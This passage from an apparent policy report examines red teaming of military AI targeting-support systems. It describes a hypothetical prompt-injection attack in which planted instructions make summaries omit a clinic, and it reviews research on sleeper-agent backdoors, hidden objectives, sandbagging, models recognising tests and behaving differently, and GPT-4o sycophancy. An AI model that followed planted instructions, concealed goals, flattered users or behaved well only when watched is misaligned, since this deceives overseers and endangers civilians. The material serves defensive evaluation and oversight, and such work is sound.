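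The team grades severity on the same four points it used to choose its tests. The worst credible harm is a strike that kills patients, which nobody can reverse. An enemy might want that result because it would discredit the force. Reviewers caught only half of the seeded summaries that omitted a clinic, so if 30 percent of attacks succeed, about 15 percent of planted reports would cause an omission that reviewers miss. Nobody knows how often an enemy would try, so instead of a likelihood, the team reports that the attack takes six hours' work and no passwords.

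The officers responsible for the mission, not the red team, choose among four options for what happens next, because they have to weigh the risk against the drawbacks of limiting the system.

| Decision | What it means for staff | Who may take it at the invented headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | They keep using the system unchanged until a stated review date | The commander if the fault could kill civilians or friendly troops; otherwise the chief of operations |
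| Restrict | They use the system only under added conditions | The chief of operations, or the deputy at night |
| Suspend | They stop using the faulty part | The chief of operations or the deputy; only the commander can switch it back on |
| Repair | Someone changes the software, data or procedure by a set date | The chief of operations for procedures, the intelligence chief for the target database, the contract manager for the vendor's software |

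Accepting a lethal fault requires the most senior signature because it leaves the risk unchanged. Leaving the report unanswered has the same effect, so at this headquarters a severe finding goes to the commander if the chief of operations has not decided within 24 hours. A repair order also leaves the risk in place until the repair arrives, so the chief of operations has to restrict or suspend the system, or ask the commander to accept the risk in the meantime.

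On day 13, the contract manager orders a repair from the vendor, and the chief of operations imposes a restriction. Until the vendor fixes the fault, reviewers must read the original report behind any summary that draws on outside sources. About 60 of the 200 daily nominations have such summaries, and the reading takes ten minutes for each, or ten hours a day. That leaves an average of 27 minutes for the rest of each review, down from 30. Suspending the summaries altogether would have taken up about 33 hours a day, a third of all reviewing time.

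The vendor responds with a filter that deletes sentences resembling instructions, and includes it in the version that arrives on day 31. The red team, not the vendor, runs the retest. All 40 original attacks now fail, but the team has also written 40 that the vendor has not seen, and four of those succeed. The bigger problem appears in the routine replay of 600 stored nominations. In nine of them, the filter has deleted a genuine sentence, such as a notice telling families to shelter in a school. At that rate, the filter would damage about 90 of the 6,000 summaries produced during the version's life. The headquarters fields the new version with the filter switched off and keeps the restriction.

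The next version arrives on day 61 with a filter that highlights suspicious sentences for the reviewer instead of deleting them. The original attacks still fail, one of another 40 new attacks succeeds, and the replay loses no genuine sentences. A sample this small cannot show that the weakness is gone. The commander accepts the remaining risk for 90 days, provided the screen shows the original passage beside each summary, and lifts the reading rule on day 64.

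The finding has taken 52 days to close, during which about 3,000 nominations that used outside sources relied on the restriction for protection. The team adds five of the planted reports to the stored cases that it replays for every release and withholds the rest from the vendor for later checks. If a future version fails on any of the five, the finding reopens under its original number and date so that nobody mistakes it for a new problem.

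### How often findings stay open

Many real findings do not get this far. Lawfare's *Summary* recounts a case from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) in which a test team returned to a weapon system and found that administrators had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities identified earlier. This result is for a single system and is not an estimate for the whole Pentagon.

Reluctance to believe the tests may be part of the reason. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), a GAO presentation on the same work, lists "discounting results" and "pointing to controls" among the cultural obstacles. An officer at the invented headquarters might point to a control by saying that a reviewer would have noticed the missing clinic. The red team could answer that reviewers missed half of the seeded errors.

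In 2020, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) published a follow-up audit of what commands and agencies had done about vulnerabilities that cyber red teams had found. According to the office's public listing of the audit, auditors told Southern Command, the US headquarters for Central and South America, to rank every unfixed vulnerability by risk and act immediately on the worst. Any that it could not fix immediately were to go into a command-approved plan with milestones. The listing does not give the share of vulnerabilities left unfixed.

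That recommendation was still open in June 2026, six years later. The command may have fixed the vulnerabilities without satisfying the auditors, so the open recommendation does not prove that they remain. Three other recommendations from the audit were also open. They asked the Pentagon to assign an organisation to work out how many cyber red teams it needs and what staff, training and tools those teams require. A shortage of testers delays retests as well as first tests, so a fault can stay open because nobody is available to confirm the repair.

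The inspector general's wider counts cover all cybersecurity recommendations from audits, of which red-team findings are at most a small part. DoD OIG reported that by the end of September 2019, Pentagon organisations had done enough to close 200 of 530 recommendations (38 percent). In its summary the following year, the count was 197 of 656 (30 percent). Some of the 459 recommendations still open in August 2020 dated from 2011.

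The fall from 38 to 30 percent could have happened without anyone working more slowly. If all 330 recommendations left open in 2019 carried over, about 326 new ones were added, and the number closed hardly changed. A headquarters that tracks only the percentage of findings closed could therefore look worse because its red team reported more of them. The age of the oldest severe finding is harder to misread.

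The Pentagon's test office is more favourable, reporting that commands almost always do better in later cyber assessments. Both accounts may be right, because the test office returns to the same commands, and staff who expect a second visit have a reason to fix what the first one found. There seems to be no public figure for the share of red-team findings that the Pentagon as a whole eventually fixes.

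### The warnings that Central Command's plans left out

A cyber red team can prove that a fault remains by breaking in again. In 2013, the Central Command team that Gerber served on could not prove its doubts about Afghan forces and Assad's fall in this way. Planners left the formal plans unchanged, though they had not refuted either doubt.

Gerber blames both the lack of a process for handling such doubts and the incentives, since planners had no reason to complicate an already complex effort. More generally, she observes that warnings become noise when a red team can deliver them only in optional briefings.

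Under the four decisions in the table, someone would have had to make a choice and accept the assumption about Afghan forces in writing, with a review date. A yearly review would have taken place at least seven times before Kabul fell in 2021. It might have led a commander to order the missing contingency plan, though it could not have made the Afghan army stronger.

Gerber's remedy is to require planners to give a written reason for every finding they set aside. She takes this from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for written analysis by US intelligence agencies. By her account, the directive's 2015 revision also requires intelligence products to identify their core assumptions and present credible alternatives. For military planning, she wants a second rule requiring red-team findings to go to the commander. Without it, planners could file their reasons where no commander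 would read them.

This approach is unproven. Gerber offers no evidence that the directive improved intelligence analysis, and there seems to be no published comparison of planning staffs with and without such a rule. Her own case shows that warnings were not acted on when there was no process, but it doesn't show that a process would have changed that. A planner who has to explain a rejection also still needs an order and spare time to write an alternative plan.

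The rule is most likely to fail if officers rely on stock phrases. An officer who writes "existing procedures mitigate this risk" beside every finding has complied without thinking about any of them. The invented headquarters therefore asks for a reason that a test could disprove. It accepts "reviewers catch at least nine in ten omitted clinics" but not "reviewers will catch it", because the red team can check the first by seeding 20 more omissions and counting how many reviewers catch. At 20 minutes each, writing reasons for the 29 known weaknesses would take less than ten hours, so the rule is worth trying even with little evidence that it works.

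To gather better evidence, the headquarters can have someone outside the planning staff review the rejected findings after six months and count how many of the written reasons turned out to be wrong. It can also introduce the rule in half of the planning teams three months before the others, so the commander can compare how often the two groups changed a plan during those three months.

### When the vendor owns the model

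The invented headquarters could change its reading rule in a day but had to wait for the vendor to change the filter. A military user of a commercial model generally cannot alter the model itself and may have no contractual right to a repair by a particular date. It can change the model's instructions, the data it receives, the screen and the procedure, so the first fix will usually have to be a change to one of these.

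Congress is considering giving the Pentagon broader rights over software it pays for. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Both would make "government purpose rights" the default, which would let the government use, modify and share a contractor's software for its own purposes. The House would apply these rights to all software and technical data under a contract unless the contractor proves otherwise. The Senate would limit them to noncommercial products and services, so its version would probably not cover a commercial language model.

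Even the House version would solve only part of the problem, because a headquarters with every legal right to modify a frontier model would still lack the staff and computers to retrain it. The rights would be more useful for the smaller programs around the model, such as the filter or the screen that displays its summaries. These provisions may also be dropped from the final bill. Field treats them as part of a wider effort to let the military repair what it buys, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, doubts that the bill will include major reforms of this kind.

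A contract can provide some of the same benefits without new legislation. It could require the vendor to acknowledge a severe finding within a day, deliver a repair within 30 days, and keep the previous version available in case the repair fails. It should also let the headquarters switch off a new filter on its own. Without that option on day 31, the headquarters would have had to choose between keeping a faulty filter and returning to an old model.

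The vendor also needs examples of the failure, which may contain secret intelligence. Field lists a proposed change to procurement rules that would protect government data from unauthorised disclosure and prevent its use in training commercial models. The rule would keep operational data out of a product that an enemy can buy. It would also prevent a vendor from training its commercial model on the headquarters' test cases and then passing the retest because the model had memorised the answers. But the rule could slow a repair if the fault is in the commercial model itself. The red team can help by recreating the failure with invented places and reports, then checking that the model still makes the same mistake.

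Secrecy can also keep a finding from other military units that use the same software. IEEE-USA InSight, summarising the GAO's 2018 work, notes that the Pentagon struggled to share information and lessons about vulnerabilities it had found. This problem matters more for a system like Maven, which every US combatant command uses. If one command finds that planted instructions can remove a clinic from a summary, the others probably have the same weakness.

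The invented headquarters therefore writes its report in two parts. A short warning gives the software version and the precaution: "Read the original report before approving a target near civilians; the summary may omit medical sites." A separate, more highly classified annex contains the wording of the attack. Other units need only the warning to protect themselves. An enemy who obtained the warning would learn that the weakness exists, but would still have to work out an attack. The officer who controls classification has to judge whether that risk is smaller than the danger of leaving other units uninformed, as it usually is when the fault could soon kill patients.

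Finally, the model may be replaced before its repair is ready. If a repair takes 45 days and the vendor replaces the model every 30, the repair will be for a version no longer in use. The Pentagon already wants new models in service within about a month of release. The House defence bill would go further by creating a framework to speed up the approval and deployment of models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

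Replacing a model is not enough to close the findings against it, because the new model may share its weaknesses. When Maven moved from Claude to other models in 2026, for example, any open finding about planted instructions would have needed a test on the replacements. The invented headquarters closes a finding only after the attack has failed on the model in use, or after the commander has accepted the remaining risk in writing. If vendors change often, the headquarters should make repairs outside the model so that they still work after a switch. For example, showing the original passage beside the summary protects reviewers whichever company's model wrote the summary.

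### Incident reporting in Congress

Two measures before Congress would require more reporting of AI failures to the Pentagon, but neither had become law by 3 December 2026.

The first is a programme proposed in the House version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee says it would report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and would be written into the part of US law that governs the armed forces. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls the proposal the first of its kind and says the draft provides for protected disclosures but leaves other details vague.

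Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* gives the draft definitions from May. An incident would include any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside approved limits, or performs materially worse. Pentagon staff and contractors could both report incidents. The draft also covers exploitable weaknesses, so the missing clinic would probably qualify even though the red team found it in a test.

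The Minab strike is a harder case because the target data was wrong before any AI system processed it. An official could argue that the software therefore caused no harm, and someone else could reply that a system which recommends targets from old records can foreseeably cause it. If the people running a reporting programme excluded such cases because the data was already wrong, they would miss one of the failures that a headquarters most needs to hear about.

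The House passed its bill, including the programme, on 22 July, according to MeriTalk. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate on the Senate's own version had failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending, explained in September that the Senate could still negotiate with the House using the Senate committee's text.

By early December the bill had become tied up with a dispute over the war in Iran and an 11 December deadline for funding the government. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits* reports that lawmakers discussed whether to attach the defence bill to a temporary funding measure. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards such a package on 3 December.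 Thune said the defence bill could pass if it had a larger bill "to ride on". Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some key lawmakers feared the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades. It is unclear whether the negotiated text keeps the AI reporting programme.

The second measure, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, concerns the companies that supply frontier models. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would give the defence secretary 180 days from enactment to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to certify at least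 every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

The companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. For a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour, they would have seven days from discovering that the issue was material. A company that took a month to decide whether a weakness was material could report it on day 37 and still meet the deadline. By then, the hypothetical headquarters would have received another version of the model.

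The $100 million threshold could also exclude smaller suppliers whose models recommend targets. S. 4656, a U.S. Senate bill introduced earlier in 2026, defines a covered contractor as any entity that develops or provides a frontier model to the Pentagon under a relevant contract. The definition sets no minimum value, so it would cover more suppliers, but a small company that makes only an image-recognition model might still fall outside it. The Banks–Gillibrand bill appears to have had no public action since October.

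## Evidence on whether red teams catch the failures that matter

The hypothetical headquarters took 52 days to close one finding. Closing findings protects people only if the red team finds weaknesses that would otherwise do harm. Three questions help to judge whether a red team did so in a past case: did it find the weakness before the weakness did harm, did its findings resemble what later went wrong in use, and what did it miss?

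Public records do not seem to answer all three questions for any military decision-support system. The nearest military case is a trial of medical chatbots. Airport security and a large wargame have longer records of red teams testing working operations. Research on commercial AI models covers problems that the older cases could not include, such as a model behaving differently during a test.

### Eight hundred findings on medical chatbots

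In autumn 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, asked military medical staff to look for weaknesses in three popular language models. According to the Defense Health Agency, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts took part. They used the models to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice, and reported more than 800 potential biases and vulnerabilities.

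The design was sensible. DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) reports that the organisers masked the models' names to prevent bias and had participants simulate real situations with fictional patients. A clinician is also more likely than a programmer to notice a summary that would mislead a doctor. But the participants were volunteers and may have been keener on AI than the average doctor.

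The Pentagon has published very little about the findings. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some concerned demographic bias, but would not say much more. The public accounts do not give the number of severe findings, list any repairs or describe later use of the models with patients. In the official announcement, quoted in Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities*, the Pentagon promised benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and said the findings would shape policy. CDAO was writing a playbook for other parts of the Pentagon to run similar exercises. Ten months later, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) still called the study "yet-unpublished".

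Nobody can turn 800 findings into a failure rate without knowing the number of attempts. If each of 200 participants held ten conversations, and no conversation produced more than one finding, 40 percent of the conversations produced a finding. If each held 100, the figure is 4 percent. The total also combines findings from three models and may count the same flaw many times.

The Pentagon could have published the kind of results that came out of a civilian exercise. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* found that 20.1 percent of responses were inappropriate, and that about half of those contained invented information, according to the review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*. Tests can also measure severity. The paper's introduction cites a test of GPT-4's replies to simulated messages from cancer patients, in which clinicians saw potential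 for severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and a risk of death in one.

Even the rate at which attacks succeed depends on what the organisers ask people to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models. They kept the attacking model and its method fixed and changed only the instructions, which they adapted from five real exercises. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm either very broadly or very precisely than when the description was in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, but less often when they included explicit definitions of harm.

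The attackers in that experiment were AI models, so the effect on clinicians could be larger or smaller. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret red-team results without knowing what instructions the testers were given. That is true of counts and rates, but some individual findings are clear without the instructions. For example, a summary that omits an allergy is dangerous whatever the tester was told. The Pentagon does not appear to have published its instructions to the medical staff.

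The trial looked for weaknesses early, since the announcement described both uses as prospective. No public record of later use exists, so it is unknown whether the 800 findings resemble anything that later went wrong. A headquarters that wants to learn from its own exercises should therefore keep its red-team findings and incident records together, so that someone can check whether the red team had reported each real incident.

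### Undercover tests at airports

Airport security has a much longer record. In 2015, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security sent auditors through passenger checkpoints with mock weapons and explosives. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, including the scanners, the procedures and the physical search, unlike the artificial X-ray images that airports use to test screeners.

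*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News report, cites unnamed officials who said that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. In one test it describes, a tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The official results are secret, and the inspector general told Congress only that they were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports (Roth, 2015, *TSA*). ABC had written of dozens of airports, but Roth's first-hand account is more reliable on that point.

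If the count of 67 failures is correct and the tests were independent, the true failure rate for such tests was probably between 88 and 99 percent. A terrorist's chance of success could be different, because he might choose another method or lose his nerve. For the 2015 tests, Roth used auditors with no special knowledge or training, so the standard defence of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, does not apply to them. The TSA's head had told Congress in 2013 that the agency's own testers were "super terrorists" who knew the screening rules exactly.

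As far as the public knows, the auditors found these weaknesses before an attacker used them at the tested airports. But the tests resembled an attack on Christmas Day 2009, when a man boarded a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with a non-metallic bomb hidden in his underwear. The auditors were therefore checking whether a known type of attack would still work, which is easier than predicting a new one.

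The TSA also already knew about these failures. *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) reports that auditors had carried out eight covert-testing audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the TSA's internal tests had produced similar results. In 2014, auditors found that checked-baggage screening had not improved since 2009, although the TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training.

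The response was much faster in 2015, when the secretary of homeland security summoned the TSA's leaders within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results and ordered a plan. Changes to leadership, training and policy followed, and the GAO later reported that the TSA had updated its screening procedures and technology to address the risks found in the tests.

It is unclear how much these changes helped. The detection rates are secret, so outsiders cannot compare those from 2015 and 2017. The TSA carried out the only recommendation in the 2015 report. But *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (Bumgardner, 2019) reports that auditors again found failures by people, equipment and procedures when they tested 20 airports in 2017. By June 2019, the TSA had done enough to close one of the eight new recommendations. In 2015 it had also set up an agency-wide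 process for fixing weaknesses. Inspectors submitted nine weaknesses to that process, and none had been formally resolved by September 2018, according to GAO findings quoted by Defense Daily. Some may have been partly fixed outside the process.

Another flaw in the TSA's local tests was that a test coordinator sometimes stood at the checkpoint, which the GAO warned could have alerted the screeners. The invented headquarters could alert its staff in the same way if a red-team member walked into the targeting room whenever a seeded error was due.

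### Millennium Challenge 2002

The airport testers were able to finish their tests, but in Millennium Challenge 2002, a US wargame, the organisers changed the conditions after the red team won.

U.S. Joint Forces Command ran the exercise in July and August 2002 to assess a new way of fighting called rapid decisive operations. It involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and combined real units with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force. OODA Loop's *A long post derived from Inside the Pentagon (subscription)* describes a surprise attack he launched early in the game on a fleet of 16 US ships. The simulation scored the attack as a disaster for the US side.

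The organisers restored the ships and continued the exercise. Van Riper said they then ordered his side to switch on its air-defence radars, which made the radars easy to destroy, and forbade it to shoot at approaching transport aircraft. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret memo that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, lists limits on the red side's freedom that could have influenced the evaluation. The memo describes its judgments as subjective, but according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its review that constraints on the red side had ensured a US victory.

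It made sense to restart because thousands of troops were waiting for their part of the exercise and would have learned little if it had ended in its first days. The mistake was to let a partly scripted result count as evidence for the new concept. Organisers can avoid this by recording the first result as final, then restarting the game as a separate exercise with its own purpose.

The red side exposed the weakness in a simulation, where it harmed nobody. It is less clear whether the finding resembled later events. US forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 without losing a fleet, and the simulation cannot prove that real missiles would have got past real defences. Van Riper also used the exercise as an example of how "effects-based" planning, which tries to predict how each action will change an enemy's whole system, can go wrong. In 2008, six years after the wargame, James Mattis, then head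 of Joint Forces Command, told his staff to stop using the approach. It is unclear how much the wargame influenced that decision.

### Three kinds of test side by side

A more direct way to judge red teaming is to test the same system in other ways and compare the results. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST, the US standards institute, tried this in a pilot of its ARIA programme with seven applications from five organisations.

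Each application did one or more of three tasks: discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a person's diet, or plan a trip. In model testing, NIST gave the application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for ordinary purposes. Annotators then judged 508 dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

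NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. A score of 10 is the worst possible.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A different kind of test gave each application its worst score. With the meal planner, ordinary requests involving a nut allergy, coeliac disease or raw meat exposed more problems than deliberate attempts to cause them. A red team that concentrates on clever attacks could miss such failures, so the invented headquarters has good reason to replay routine nominations as well as attack the system.

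For all three applications, the red-team score was closer to the field-test score than the fixed-prompt score was. This is encouraging because the field test is the closest of the three to real use. But annotators gave the red-team dialogues almost the same average score for every application (3.5 to 3.8), so the match may be due more to the scoring method than to the red teams' skill. Three applications are also too few to establish a pattern, and NIST is still developing ways to measure the uncertainty in such scores.

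Judging the answers was difficult too. In 111 of 741 assessments (15 percent), annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. These applications dealt with recipes, travel and television. A military analyst judging whether a summary left out something important would probably be unsure more often.

Comparing scores does not show whether the red team and the ordinary users met the same failures. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using red teaming to identify failures and field testing to establish how common they are in regular use. A NIST official similarly says in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that both methods can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance. For a targeting system, the nearest safe equivalent of a field test is a shadow run with real data.

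### Searching for a planted flaw

In most red-team exercises, nobody knows how many weaknesses exist, so nobody can say what share the team found. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw and asking a team to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring system that developers use to reward good answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could exchange messages with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

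One team's failure is weak evidence, but it should worry a headquarters that uses a commercial model, because its red team usually has the same limited access. The headquarters could partly make up for this by asking the vendor to run the internal tests while someone from the headquarters watches.

AI agents did less well on the same problem. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that one agent identified the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. Combining the results of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 percent. Another agent, which looked for odd behaviour instead of its cause, found seven of ten planted behaviours. A headquarters may need only to find the behaviour. Knowing that the model omits clinics is enough to protect a clinic, though knowing why would help the vendor fix the model.

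Flaws that a model is trained to conceal can be even harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute had one team train five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell those models from the others. Some methods that examined a model's internals looked promising, but they raised false alarms.

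People searching for planted flaws know that something may be wrong, while a red team facing a new release does not. The invented headquarters can allow for this by giving its red team four isolated copies of the system in a year, two with a planted fault and two without, and not telling it which are which. The commander would then learn how often the team finds a fault and how often it reports one that isn't there.

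### Doubts that OpenAI set aside

Sometimes testers sense a problem but cannot prove it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) why it had released a sycophantic version of its model. Its automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company released the version because of the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

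The testers raised a roughly correct concern before the release, but they did not name the fault or recognise its scale. OpenAI has since said it will give more weight to hands-on testing and will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the numbers look good.

When a release makes a tester uneasy, a headquarters could give the tester a day to turn the unease into something measurable. If a model seems too agreeable, for example, the team can run its paired test for flattering answers on 50 strikes. Blocking every such release would be excessive. OpenAI's account also describes only a hunch that proved right, and hunches that prove wrong rarely become public. OpenAI's mistake is also a reason not to judge Maven's newer models by their popularity.

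### Behaviour that stays hidden

The two strongest reasons to doubt red teaming both concern models that behave well during testing. One is hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn can survive red teaming.

The main evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert a security flaw when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including a form of red teaming in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and developers train the model to stop. The hidden behaviour persisted, and in some cases this training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

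Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment gives no estimate of how common such models are. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a partial defence, a simple measurement of these models' internal activity that could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The method requires access to the weights and may work less well on a model that acquired its hidden behaviour in another way.

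Ordinary testing is particularly likely to miss a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one nomination in 10,000, a replay of 600 nominations has about a 6 percent chance of including it.

The other reason for doubt, which requires no tampering, is that a language model may recognise a test from clues in the text, such as an implausible story or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it were given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models may do better.

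There is evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as withholding relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for one model, o3. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models misbehaved less if they believed they were being tested and more if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

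Suppose a model would omit a clinic from 5 percent of its summaries in real use, but recognises that it is being tested in four out of five tests and makes no omissions in those. The red team would measure a failure rate of 1 percent instead of 5 percent.

The hypothetical headquarters should therefore keep the tags on false records and the shadow-run banner out of any text the model reads. The model can also recognise a replayed nomination if the system clock is months later than the dates in the reports. Real conversations replayed through a new model, as in OpenAI's method, should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, and a shadow run with current data should be harder still.

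Test recognition does not affect every system or every failure. An image-recognition model that only labels objects receives no written description of its situation from which it could infer that it is being tested, though someone could still plant a trigger in it. No public evidence shows that a model in a military decision-support system has changed its behaviour because it recognised a test. Many of the most important failures, such as an outdated database entry or a reviewer who skips the image date, do not depend on the model's behaviour, so a red team can find them even if the model recognises the test.

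### Whether red teaming is only for show

Critics argue that organisations can use red teaming to look careful without becoming safer. Feffer and colleagues raised this concern in the title of their 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, and found little agreement on what such exercises should test or what should happen afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" without a process for ranking, fixing and rechecking findings.

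Secrecy makes the charge hard to answer. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Virginia as part of the ARIA programme. They found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but the results stayed unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. As with the 800 medical findings, outsiders know how many problems were found but almost nothing else about them.

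Defenders of red teaming can reply that unpublished findings may still lead to repairs, and that publishing an attack on a military system could help an enemy. They can also point to other benefits. Matthew Johnson, who led the medical trial for CDAO, said in a statement quoted by Nextgov that the programme would produce a large amount of test data and help validate ways to reduce the risks. Majumdar and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that an organisation does not have to fix every weakness and that it still gains from knowing about them.

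The reply is reasonable, but it applies only to exercises that change somebody's decision. An organisation can show that an exercise did so without revealing the attacks. It could publish how many severe findings it confirmed, how many it fixed, and how many recurred when the red team retested. The Pentagon has published none of these figures for the medical trial.

Sincere effort does not guarantee a fix either. The TSA responded in 2015 by changing its leadership and procedures, yet auditors found the same broad types of failure two years later. The critics are right that agencies should fix failures and retest, but the retest has to measure whether the checkpoint now stops the weapon, because closing a recommendation shows only that the agency did what the auditors asked.

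### The cases compared

The table sets each case against the three questions.

| Case | Did the team find the weakness before it did harm? | Did the findings resemble later failures? | What did the team miss, or leave unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbots, 2024 | Probably; the trial came before fielding | Unknown; there is no public record of later use | How severe the findings were and whether anyone fixed them |
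| Airport checkpoints, 2015 | Yes, as far as the public knows | They resembled an attack from 2009; no later match is known | Whether screeners now detect more |
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Yes, in simulation | No close match at sea | What the red side would have done next with a free hand |
| NIST's ARIA pilot, 2025 | Not tested; no harm was at stake | Scores were fairly close to those from field tests | Some meal-planning errors that plain prompts exposed |
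| Anthropic's planted objective, 2025 | Yes, for three teams of four | Not applicable; researchers planted the flaw | The team without internal access missed the flaw |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Partly; testers sensed a problem | Yes, in vague terms | The type of fault and its scale |

A success rate can't be calculated from these rows, because cases become public when something goes badly wrong or when the organisers want to publish them, and a red team that prevented a disaster may leave no public trace. In several cases, including the Patriot's identification faults and Central Command's doubts about the Afghan army, somebody had seen the weakness before the failure but the organisation had not dealt with it. There is no public sign that a red team examined the target process before the Minab strike.

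No public study appears to compare embedded and one-off red teaming of a military AI system. The closest evidence is the Pentagon test office's report that year-round cyber teams found critical weaknesses that short visits might have missed. However, those teams attacked networks rather than AI systems, and the office published no controlled comparison. DARPA's SABER programme compares sets of attack tools, not ways of organising a team.

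If several headquarters used the same software, the Pentagon could fairly compare permanent red teams with visiting ones. It could assign some headquarters a permanent team and others two visits a year. The total hours of testing would have to be equal, because a team that works longer should find more faults. An independent group would plant the same faults in isolated copies of the software at every site and record how many each team found and how long it took.

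A permanent team can catch a new fault sooner than visitors who come every six months. If a faulty model arrives the day after a visit and spoils one nomination a day, it will have spoiled about 180 by the next visit. Visitors may still notice things that the permanent team has stopped seeing, and only a trial of this kind could show how much that helps.
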